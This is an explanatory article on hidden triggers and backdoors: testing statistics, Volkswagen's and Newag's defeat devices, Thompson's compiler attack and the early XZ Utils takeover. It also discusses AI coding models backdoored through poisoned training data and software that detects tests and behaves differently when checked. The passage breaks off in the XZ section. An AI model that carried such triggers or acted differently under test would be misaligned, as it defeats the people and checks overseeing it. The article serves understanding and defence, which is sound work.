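# Hidden triggers in AI-generated code and rare failures in self-driving cars: why testing misses them and how they are analysed afterwards

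## What a hidden trigger is, and what a passed test shows

A hidden trigger is an input or situation that makes software behave differently from how it behaved in all of its makers' tests. Investigators have found hidden triggers in diesel engines, trains and a widely used compression tool, and researchers have trained them into AI models that write code. Self-driving cars face a similar problem when they meet a road situation that no designer imagined. Sometimes a person put the trigger there and sometimes nobody knew it existed, but in every case the software otherwise worked normally.

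A few lines of code are enough to show the problem. Suppose that a bank wants two employees to approve every large payment, and that it works out the number of approvals with this (invented) function:

```python
def approvals_needed(account, date):
    needed = 2
    if date == "2027-03-14":
        needed = needed - 1
    if account == 40718823:
        needed = needed - 1
    return needed
```

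Both exceptions look reasonable. On 14 March 2027 the bank requires only one approval because it is moving offices and half the staff is away. It also requires only one for payments to account 40718823, which belongs to a supplier it pays every week. But each exception subtracts one from the usual two approvals, so a payment to that supplier on that day needs none, which nobody at the bank wanted.

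A tester who picks an ordinary account and an ordinary day gets 2, which is right. A more careful tester reads the code first, then tries the moving day with an ordinary account and the supplier on an ordinary day. Both tests give 1, which is also right. These two tests run every line of the function and take each "if" both ways, so a coverage tool, which records how much of a program the tests have run, would show 100%. They still miss the bug because it occurs only when both exceptions apply, and no single line contains it. Testing all four combinations would expose it, but the number of combinations doubles with each new exception, and thirty exceptions make just over a billion. Testing only pairs of exceptions would catch this bug and takes just 435 tests for thirty exceptions, but it would miss a bug that needs three conditions at once.

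The **trigger** is the input that switches the program from its normal behaviour to a different one, here the date together with the account number. The **payload** is what the program does once the trigger is present, here letting the payment through. If a dishonest programmer wrote both exceptions to rob the bank, the function contains a **backdoor**, a trigger and payload that somebody deliberately added and hid from the user. (Security specialists often use that word only for a secret way past a login and call code that waits for a date a logic bomb. The wider sense used here covers both.) If two honest programmers added the exceptions in different years and neither considered the other's, the function contains a **rare fault**, an unintended error that appears only under unusual conditions. The code is the same in both cases, so testing it cannot show whether the behaviour was intended.

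People have exploited that ambiguity. In July 2019 a contract employee of Siemens pleaded guilty to planting logic bombs in software he had written for the company. They made the software malfunction after a certain time, and Siemens then paid him to fix it. Nobody noticed for two years, until something needed attention while he was out of town and he had to hand over the password.

### Three origins of a hidden condition

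The contractor's condition was written in the code, so another person with access to the code and a reason to look could in principle find the line.

An AI model that writes code has no such line. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, the parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the model's output resembles the examples. If the examples pair a certain word in the request with unsafe code, the model can learn that pairing as it learns everything else. An attacker may arrange this by **poisoning**, which means putting chosen examples into the training data, and the result is a **backdoored model**. The pairing may also arise unintentionally. In both cases the trigger can be in the request and absent from the program the model writes. A reviewer of that program sees an ordinary security hole, of the kind human programmers often leave, and has no way of knowing that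 the model would have written safe code if the request had been phrased differently.

The third origin is a situation nobody foresaw, such as a fire hose lying across a self-driving car's lane. The fault is an omission, so a search for something that should not be there, like a faulty line of code or a suspicious training example, may find nothing.

Tests miss both backdoors and unforeseen road situations because they do not include the input that matters. Testing is worth much less against a backdoor, though, because someone chose that input. How often fire hoses appear in traffic depends on how often fires occur, not on what the engineers have tested, so enough driving will eventually turn one up. Someone who plants a backdoor can pick a trigger that will practically never occur in ordinary use, study the tests to evade them, and then supply the trigger when they want to.

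### The arithmetic of a clean test run

Suppose that a fraction p of all inputs sets off the payload, and that a tester draws n inputs at random. A single test misses with probability 1 − p. All n tests miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one input in a million meets a condition, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding such an input. Raising the chance to 95% takes about three million tests. The bad input to the bank's function is far harder to find. Eight-digit account numbers and the 365 days of one year make 36.5 billion combinations, and only one of them is bad. About one in 3.65 million runs of 10,000 random tests would find it.

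A tester who sees no failures can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So zero failures in n tests put the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for groups of more than 30 patients.

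Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore mean fewer than about 3 failures in 10,000 uses. That is enough for a photo album, but a bank that makes a million payments a day could have 300 failures a day and still be within that limit.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and this is a bigger problem than the small numbers. A tester who takes every date from 2026 can run the bank's function forever without a failure. The resulting bound is valid for payments made in 2026 but does not apply to payments made on 14 March 2027. A backdoor makes the problem worse, because p measures how often ordinary use hits the trigger, while an attacker can hit it deliberately. The failure rate can be one in a trillion during testing and 100% during the theft. An attacker can also lock the trigger with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can produce the input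 that sets it off.

Testing every possible input would work for the bank's function, though it could take a computer some time. But a single 64-bit number, the ordinary size in a modern computer, has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second takes about 585 years. Eight letters of plain text fill 64 bits, and a request to a coding model is usually much longer.

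### Reading, scanning, fuzzing and proving

Programmers commonly use four other methods besides random tests. Each partly overcomes the low odds of hitting a trigger by chance, but each can miss certain kinds of triggers.

In **code review**, a second person reads a change before it goes into the product. The reviewer can question the purpose of code, which a test cannot do, and ask for example why an account number appears in the middle of a payment function. Reviewers are likely to miss a problem when its two halves arrive in separate changes, years apart, or when the wrong code looks almost exactly like the right code. In 2003 somebody slipped two lines into a copy of the source of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The lines appeared to check whether a user was the administrator, but they had one equals sign where the check needed two. In the language C, a single equals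 sign assigns a value, so the code made the user the administrator. It could have passed for a typing error. Reviewing source code also does not help if the harmful part exists only in the **binary**, the compiled form that the machine runs.

**Static analysis** means examining a program without running it, normally with another program that traces how values move through the code. It can check paths that no test has taken, and it is good at finding known patterns of danger, such as text from a stranger that ends up inside a database command. To cover all paths it has to approximate, so it produces **false positives**, which are alarms about code that is fine, and programmers who get too many of these stop reading them. It also needs a definition of what counts as wrong. The bank's function matches no general pattern of danger, since functions are allowed to return zero.

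**Fuzzing** is automated testing with generated inputs, often millions of them. A good fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program and varies them further, which works much better than trying inputs purely at random. Some fuzzers also copy constants from the program's comparisons, and one of those might well find 40718823. But a careful attacker would store only a scrambled form of the number, from which the original is hard to recover, and the fuzzer would have to guess. Fuzzers also look mostly for crashes, and a payment that goes through without approval doesn't cause one.

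**Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written requirement for every possible input, however rare. It would suit the bank's program: given the requirement that the answer must never be less than 1, a prover would find the date and account number that break it. Someone has to write the requirement down first, but a bank's approval rule fits on one line. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes two further weaknesses. A proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Nobody has a complete formal description of a city street, for example.

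### Failure rates too low to test for

Aviation faced this arithmetic early because it requires extremely high reliability. The figure people quote most often for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year lifetime, and that covers only one of the many systems on board.

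In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot show that software is that good. They start from the formula above. They note that software does not wear out and is either right or wrong for a given input, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so failures occur as if by chance. To meet a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, a flight computer handling ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million billion. At that limit, the average time to the first failure is ten billion hours. One copy on a test bench would need about 1.14 million years to run that long, and 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years. Even these figures are optimistic, because a test that ends at a single failure leaves a great deal of statistical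 doubt. By the 3/n rule, a tester who wanted 95% confidence from a run with no failures would need roughly three times as long.

Finding and fixing bugs, then projecting the improvement forward, can take too much testing to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend held, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

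Debugging first removes the faults that cause errors often, so the faults that remain hardly ever cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No test department would encounter such a fault. But if 5,000 customers ran the program continuously and used it in much the same way, one of them would encounter it about once a year. This is why so many rare faults are discovered only after release.

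They also put the point in terms of belief. An observer who has no prior opinion about a program, and who watches it run for some number of hours without a failure, is entitled to even odds that it will run for the same number of hours again without one. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch a billion. Anyone who claims more after a shorter test is relying on something besides the test, and the two authors ask what it is. Bridge engineers have a good answer, because a bridge that holds fifty tonnes will hold forty. Software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events, so its behaviour on one input is a poor guide to its behaviour on a similar one.

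Another proposed solution is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the three versions vote. Three mediocre programs would make one excellent system if they failed independently, but they do not. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Far more versions failed on the same inputs than independence would predict, because some inputs are difficult for every team. For very reliable systems, testing also cannot establish whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though the true failure rate was several hundred times what independence implied.

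The argument concerns extreme reliability, and nobody disputes that testing can establish a failure rate of one in a thousand. It is also weaker for slow systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that makes one decision a day, and that a tester can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Computers have also become much faster since 1993. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini granted that simulation had made very long test runs possible. But they held that even after a billion simulated hours, doubt remains about the simulator and about whatever decides whether each answer was correct. They still thought their basic message valid. They also complained that others kept attributing to them a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when they thought the limit depends on the system and the available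 evidence. They were disappointed that, although formal proof tools had improved, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Engineers have made the same calculation for self-driving cars, in miles instead of hours. A passed test is weaker evidence against a backdoor than either paper suggests. Both assume that inputs arise from real-world conditions and that tests can reproduce those conditions, but neither assumption holds when an attacker chooses the input.

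### How much code AI now writes

AI models write a growing share of the code that people review and test, so a condition hidden in a model could affect many programs. The size of that share is hard to estimate because nearly all the figures come from companies' own reports, and several of those companies sell coding tools.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in its 2026 filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution. The filing also warns that no outside party has verified several of the company's operating figures. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its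 New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code, which its engineers must approve, at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called the percentage a poor measure, saying that AI now influences nearly every line, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. The Russian company Yandex put AI's share of its new lines of code at 90% for November, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* (2026).

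A **coding agent** is an AI system that writes, edits and runs code over many steps with little human input. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to company data cited in Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

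Developers asked about their own work give lower numbers than the AI companies do. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professionals between May and July 2026. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* reported that the average respondent estimated agents had generated about 47% of the previous month's code outright. This figure is also self-reported, though the respondents have less to gain from a high number.

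Code review has not sped up to match. UA.News' *AI zwiększyła ilość kodu, lecz nie wydań oprogramowania* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, which covered more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. They found that after the companies adopted coding agents, the average time to merge a pull request rose by 49%, and the share of pull requests to which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled. Agents wrote 23% of the review comments, and people wrote the rest.

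## Volkswagen's engines and Newag's trains: conditions found by reading the compiled software

The people who investigated Volkswagen's diesel engines and the trains of the Polish manufacturer Newag did not have the source code, as code reviewers usually do. They had only the machines and the compiled software stored in them. Human programmers wrote the software in both cases, so the code contained a condition that investigators could find.

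### How an engine controller detects a test

Before a new car model goes on sale, regulators check its exhaust in a laboratory. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and a driver follows a fixed speed profile. The profile for the US city test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. The profile is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, which means a carmaker knows in advance how fast the car should be going at each second.

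Volkswagen had a reason to use that knowledge. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx) and soot, and reducing one often increases the other. For example, feeding some exhaust back into the engine cuts NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles under normal load, although the company had to make it last 120,000.

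Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how the software got around this conflict. They studied the EDC17, an engine-control computer made by Bosch. Bosch also writes the code, which carmakers adapt to each model by setting numerical constants. In its documentation, Bosch calls the part that detects a test the "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer is Volkswagen. This part sets a single variable to 1 if the car may be in a test and to 0 if it is on the road.

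The variable becomes 1 when the engine starts, provided that the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals. That is the normal pressure at an altitude of about 2,000 metres, so nearly every start meets these conditions. The software then tracks the distance driven and the time since the car first exceeded a certain speed. For each test, it stores two curves giving the shortest and longest distances a car in that test could have covered at each moment. If the actual distance falls outside the range between the curves, the software rules out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it has ruled out every stored test, the variable changes to 0. For example, a car that covers 20 km in the first ten minutes has gone too far to be in the US city test, while a car stuck in a traffic jam soon has not gone far enough.

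Early versions had no such curves and relied on simpler signs, such as the number of engine revolutions since the start. Curves first appear in software from May 2007, with five pairs. There were seven pairs by early 2009 and ten in later versions. Three of the ten pairs also came with a steering check, which ruled out a test if the driver held the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for a second, since a car on rollers doesn't need steering. The check was useful because some of the bands between these curves were very wide. One fitted ten different official tests, so it would have fitted many ordinary trips too. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in only four versions, apparently all for the Passat and released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen.

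When the variable changes, the engine switches to a second set of constants. The researchers traced how this affects the amount of fuel injected and the amount of exhaust fed back into the engine. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

The software treats every trip as a test until something rules that out, because missing a real test could expose the whole scheme, while mistaking a trip to the supermarket for a test only makes the car run cleanly for a while. A crude detector is therefore good enough if it never mistakes a test for an ordinary trip. In the early 1990s General Motors used the air conditioning as its detector, since it was always off in tests. When a driver turned it on, the engines of certain Cadillacs switched to a richer fuel mixture, which prevented stalling but exceeded the carbon monoxide limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to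 recall the cars.

Unlike the bank's rare trigger, Volkswagen's is ordinary driving, and the official test is the rare condition. A laboratory that repeated only that test would learn only how the cars behave on rollers, however many times it ran it.

### What road measurements could show

In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published exhaust measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on public roads with portable analysers on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted about 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and a Volkswagen Passat about 5 to 20 times, although both had passed on a dynamometer. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments or the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

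The measurements did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen at first told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were responsible. It did not admit until September 2015 that it had used a defeat device, the legal term for software or hardware of this kind. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), which applies the idea to AI models, defines a defeat device by three features: a part that recognises the test, a switch in behaviour, and a resulting gap between test and normal use. The road tests had established the gap, but outsiders had to read the software to see the other two.

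Conditional behaviour is not illegal in itself, since every engine controller adjusts to temperature and load. US rules forbid a device that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that drivers can expect to meet, with exceptions for purposes such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage. The manufacturer must also declare such devices. According to *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held that switches the maker had neither described nor justified in its application were illegal. Legality therefore depends on both the code and what the company told the regulator.

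A laboratory can learn more from the official test by changing it slightly. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes an experiment with the European test cycle in which a driver followed a modified profile that stayed within 14 km/h of the official speed. The car's NOx emissions were 3.24 times as high as in the official test, an increase of 404 milligrams per kilometre. Another modified profile raised them by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre. The method assumes that similar trips should produce similar emissions, so a sudden jump needs an explanation. It works without access to the code, but it cannot identify the condition behind the jump, and someone has to choose a variation that triggers it.

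### Searching 963 copies of engine software

Felix Domke, an independent researcher, was the first outsider to analyse Volkswagen's device. He extracted the software from his own Volkswagen Sharan and found the acoustic condition in it. He then logged data while driving the car through the test cycle to confirm that the condition worked as he thought. He later joined Contag's group, which wanted to know how many other software versions contained the same condition.

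The group had no help from the manufacturers. It got Bosch's documentation and many of the binaries from car enthusiasts who trade engine-tuning material online. Other binaries came from a Volkswagen portal that supplies software updates to repair shops. The researchers could not be certain that the documents were genuine, but the documents carried Bosch's copyright notice, and the acoustic condition they describe matched the code in the binaries.

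A **firmware image** is a complete copy of the software stored in a device. The researchers could not easily run the images outside a car, so they wrote a static analysis tool, CurveDiff, which examines each one as follows:

1. It translates the machine code into readable instructions and finds the function that looks up a value on a curve. Bosch's operating system supplies this function, so it hardly changes from one version to the next.
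2. It rewrites the code so that each variable receives a value only once. This makes it possible to trace any value back to its origin.
3. It looks for pairs of curve lookups that use the same input, here time, but different curves, and whose results serve as the upper and lower limits for a third value, here distance.
4. It extracts the two curves and compares them with the official test cycles. These list speeds, so the tool first adds them up into distances. A test counts as a match if it stays between the curves for the first 90% of its length. The tool ignores the rest because some versions stopped checking shortly before the end of a test, when a switch would hardly affect the measured result.

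The researchers chose to search for curves partly because a manufacturer would struggle to dispute such evidence. Engine software needs temperature readings, but it has no obvious use for a table of how far a car travels in each minute of a government test.

They ran the tool on 963 images. It completed 924, ran out of time on 20 and could not process 19. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 926.) It flagged 406 images, or 44% of those it completed. In 333 of these, at least one pair of curves was active. In the others, the manufacturer had filled in values that no trip could match, which disabled the check. The tool took less than two minutes per image on average, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test.

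A flagged image is only a potential defeat device, because a car can contain the detector without using its result. The researchers therefore checked whether the acoustic condition affected exhaust recirculation. They found a connection in at least 268 images, and in 247 of these the stored constants made a difference. Some flagged images date from as late as October 2016, more than a year after the EPA accused Volkswagen. The flag does not show that those cars were still cheating, since other settings may have prevented the switch.

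Comparing versions also showed how the device had developed. In documentation from 2005, the acoustic condition affects only fuel injection and fuel supply pressure. By 2009 it affects ten subsystems, including the soot filter. Engineers kept extending the feature for years, so it is hard to believe that it was an old experiment someone had forgotten to remove, an explanation that a single version might have left open.

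CurveDiff finds only devices that resemble Volkswagen's. The same group found a different kind in the Fiat 500X by reading the car's documentation and software by hand. The car has a catalyst that traps NOx and needs regular cleaning, which uses fuel. The software has two cleaning schedules, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". At 1,600 seconds after the engine starts, it switches from the first schedule to the second and cleans the catalyst less often. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. CurveDiff would not have detected Fiat's device because the device needs only a clock. CurveDiff also examines each function separately, so it can miss a check that programmers have spread over several. The researchers confirmed some of its findings by hand but did not report how often it was wrong.

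Domke has continued the work. In *10 years of Dieselgate*, a talk he gave with Burger, he describes taking apart dozens of engine controllers and says courts often agreed that the suspicious logic he found was a defeat device.

### Trains that would not start after a service

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-western Poland, owned eleven of Newag's Impuls trains, which needed a major service after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, about $750,000 less than Newag's. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports what happened next, based on a talk by the researchers SPS eventually hired.

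In spring 2022, SPS took the first train apart, serviced it according to the manufacturer's 20,000 pages of instructions and put it back together. The onboard computer showed the train as ready, but it did not move because no power reached the motors. The same thing happened to the second train. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the instructions did not mention one. With penalties of more than $1,000 a day for each idle train, somebody at SPS searched the internet for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, a group known for winning hacking competitions. Three people took the job: Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz.

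The researchers first had to get the software out of the train's computer. The manufacturer's tools could load new software but not copy the existing software. One of the researchers' two spare computers stopped responding when they loaded an older version. They eventually found a debugging interface, a connection meant for the computer's developers, and copied the memory through it byte by byte. The processor belonged to the same family as the one in Bosch's engine controller. They had to improve Ghidra, a free program for analysing compiled software, before it could handle the code properly.

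Next they copied the memory of several trains, some working and some stuck, and compared the copies. Almost every train had a different software version and set of functions, so the copies differed in more than whatever caused the problem. They looked for values that were set in one train and zero in another, and tried changing them. They could do this at a desk because the computer ran for a while outside the train and showed whether it was ready to power the motors. Less than a day before the operator planned to cancel SPS's contract, they found a combination that seemed to work, but it failed in the train because they had forgotten one value. After they corrected this, the train started at 8:42 a.m., 48 minutes before the operator's representatives were due.

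By then the researchers knew how to unlock a train but not why it had locked. Finding out took months of reading code from dozens of trains. In one program they noticed the numbers 53.13845 and 17.99011, which turned out to be the map coordinates of a site near Bydgoszcz station owned by PESA, a competing manufacturer that also services trains. The code defined seven such areas, all of them workshops. If a train spent at least ten days in one of them, the software prevented it from running again. One area belonged to Newag and had an additional condition, which the researchers took to be for testing.

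They also found code that blocked a train after somebody replaced a certain part, which the code recognised by serial number, and code that made one train break down after a million kilometres. Some trains could be unlocked from the driver's cab with a particular sequence of button presses. After the press reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed that option. On one train, the onboard computer sent information about the locks to a device connected to a mobile phone modem. Nothing stopped working when they removed the device. Twenty-four of the 29 trains they examined had functions that did not appear in the official instructions.

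Another train reported a broken compressor on 21 November 2022, although mechanics found nothing wrong with it. The condition in its software amounted to this:

```python
if day >= 21 and month >= 11 and year >= 2021:
    report_compressor_failure()
```

The programmer presumably meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards", as the train was due for service that month. But the code checks day, month and year separately, so the failure disappears on 1 December, when the day is only 1, returns on 21 December and disappears again on 1 January. Nobody saw the lock that year because the train had gone in for service before 21 November and did not return to work until January 2022. If the researchers are right, the condition is a backdoor, and a bug in it delayed the failure by a year, to a time when the train was not in a workshop and the breakdown was much harder to explain.

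### Newag's denial and the court cases

Newag denies having put any locks in its trains. Woźniak's *Newag admits* (2024) reports that the company told him its source code contained no such function, suggested that competitors had tampered with the software, and referred to a theory that the hackers had caused the trouble. 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* reports that Newag demanded that the repaired trains be withdrawn immediately, saying they might now be unsafe.

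Newag then sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for copyright infringement and defamation (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). The copyright proceedings began on 28 August 2024, and Newag is asking for almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. According to Woźniak, Newag states in its own claim that the researchers installed no modified software, which undermines the theory that they wrote the locks.

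The EU's highest court has ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn the binary back into something like source code) to correct errors, even if that means disabling a function. The trains' computers store their program and settings in different kinds of memory, and the researchers changed only settings. Changing the program would have meant certifying the trains again, so they did not repair the train with the date condition. Newag argues that changing a setting corrects no error, and that decompiling was therefore unnecessary and illegal. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who fixed a car by tightening one screw never needed to know how the engine works. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) also argues that neither the researchers nor SPS nor the railway was a lawful holder of the control software, since the railway had never bought a licence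 for it.

The evidence that the locks existed is strong. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' conclusions credible, and the trains belonged to several operators in different parts of the country. Woźniak also points to the screens in the driver's cab, which run on a separate system. They apparently displayed a copyright warning when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, and the locking code used the same 21-day limit. An outsider who planted the locks would have had to match the other system's limit, either deliberately or by coincidence. Newag told him it did not know what set off the warnings because it had not written them.

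The binary does not show who wrote it, however, so a court would need other evidence, such as the company's development records. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* reports that competition and law enforcement authorities took up the matter. According to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau has been auditing a 2016 contract for 17 Newag trains since 26 March 2024 to find out about technical solutions that the company may have used. Neither account reports a verdict or a criminal charge, and the state of the proceedings in late 2026 is unclear.

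### What the analysts had to go on

In both cases, analysts knew there was a cause to find because there was a symptom outside the software. Dragon Sector had reason to spend months on unfamiliar code because a train in perfect condition would not move. Analysts could also use the symptom to test their explanations, as Domke did on his own car and Dragon Sector did by starting the train. They would have had neither advantage with a payload that quietly copied a password.

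Dragon Sector narrowed its search by comparing locked trains with working ones. If every Impuls had locked on the same day, it would have had no working copy to compare, and settings that were the same everywhere would not have stood out. Contag's group had an advantage because the official test cycles were public, so it could recognise a suspicious curve even in a single firmware image.

Both groups also had a manufacturer's suspected motive to guide their search. A program that scans for known security holes would treat the Bydgoszcz coordinates as ordinary numbers, but people wondering why trains failed in competitors' workshops could see why they mattered. Anyone given a single binary and no complaint about it has much less to go on, including the AI agents that researchers have begun to use for such searches.

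## XZ Utils: a backdoor missing from the source code that reviewers read

Contag's group and Dragon Sector would probably have found the hidden conditions much sooner with the source code. But reading source code helps only if the program that runs matches it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to make a program differ from its source code without leaving any trace in the source.

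### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is a program that turns source code into a binary. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to produce the new one. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a compiler can inherit behaviour this way that no longer appears in its source code.

His harmless example is a character code. In the language C, "\n" stands for a new line. A programmer who wants "\v" to stand for a vertical tab must first write into the compiler's source that "\v" means character number 11. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", because the compiler can now translate it. Every later compiler then gets the number from the one before, even though it no longer appears in the source.

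A backdoor can travel the same way:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program. From that source, the compiler now produces a login program that accepts the user's real password and also a password Thompson has chosen.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. He therefore adds more code, which recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the new compiler. To do so, it has to reproduce its own text, an old programming puzzle with a known solution.
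3. He compiles the altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both additions from the source. Whenever someone compiles the clean source with the installed compiler, the new binary contains them again.

In Thompson's attack, the trigger is a piece of source code and the payload is a doctored binary. Someone could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, recompile both, and still have the backdoor. Thompson added that he could have picked any other program that handles programs, or even a processor's microcode, where a backdoor would be even harder to find.

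He also tried it on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the doctored compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself, though Thompson was not sure they ever realised what they had found. That compiler never left Bell Labs, but in 2015 a cruder attack on programming tools reached the public. App developers installed a counterfeit copy of Apple's Xcode, which added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps by one security company's estimate.

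### Compiling twice to check a compiler

For years nobody had a practical defence against Thompson's attack. Wheeler worked one out from a short suggestion by another programmer, Henry Spencer, and called it **diverse double-compiling**. Suppose that A is the suspect compiler's binary, S is its supposed source, and T is an unrelated compiler that can also compile S. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself from S, the check has three steps:

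1. Compile S with T. The result, B, will not match A byte for byte, because two compilers translate the same source differently. But if A is honest, A and B behave identically, since both come from S.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A was compiled faithfully from S, A and C must match, because two programs that behave identically compiled the same source. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it differs from C, which lacks the backdoor because neither S nor T contained it. If a different compiler produced A, such as an older version, the first step uses that compiler's source instead.

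Wheeler complains that people keep misreading this as a claim that different compilers produce identical binaries. The check does not require that, but it does depend on other assumptions. T must interpret the language as S requires. The compiler must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so the tester must deal with things like embedded dates. And T must not contain a trigger and payload that would affect this particular compilation. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. The defender chooses T after the attack, and could write one specially, so an attacker would have to corrupt compilers without knowing which one the defender will use.

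A match proves only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source. Wheeler proved the method formally and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate backdoor. He believes the first publicly acknowledged use by others was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a clean starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system. Its developers got identical binaries on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC, and later with another compiler. Wheeler thinks this increases confidence only a little, because the three distributions shared so many components.

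### How "Jia Tan" took over a compression tool

Whoever was behind the XZ Utils backdoor did not have to corrupt a compiler. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most **Linux distributions** (complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel) include. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him small bug fixes and improvements. These looked legitimate, and Jia Tan eventually wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

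In 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens pressed Collin by email for several months to make Jia Tan a maintainer. *Closing the Chain* (2025) treats them as suspected sock puppets, fake accounts used by one person to pose as several people. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with permission to change the code directly, and first published a release in March 2023.

Jia Tan then took over other parts of the project, becoming the main contact for XZ Utils bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. In July 2023 Jia Tan switched off a feature called ifunc in the fuzzing builds. This feature lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts, and the backdoor later relied on it. By January 2024 Jia Tan also controlled the project's website.

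Code review depends on a second person who has no stake in the change. The person who added the XZ Utils backdoor had by then become the one everyone trusted to check contributions.

### Test files, release archives and build conditions

Open-source projects usually publish their code in two forms. The **repository** holds the current files and a history of every change, and most reviewers read the code there. For each version, a maintainer also uploads a **release archive**, which distributions often use to build their packages. The archive normally contains some automatically generated files that are not in the repository, so a difference between the two does not look suspicious.

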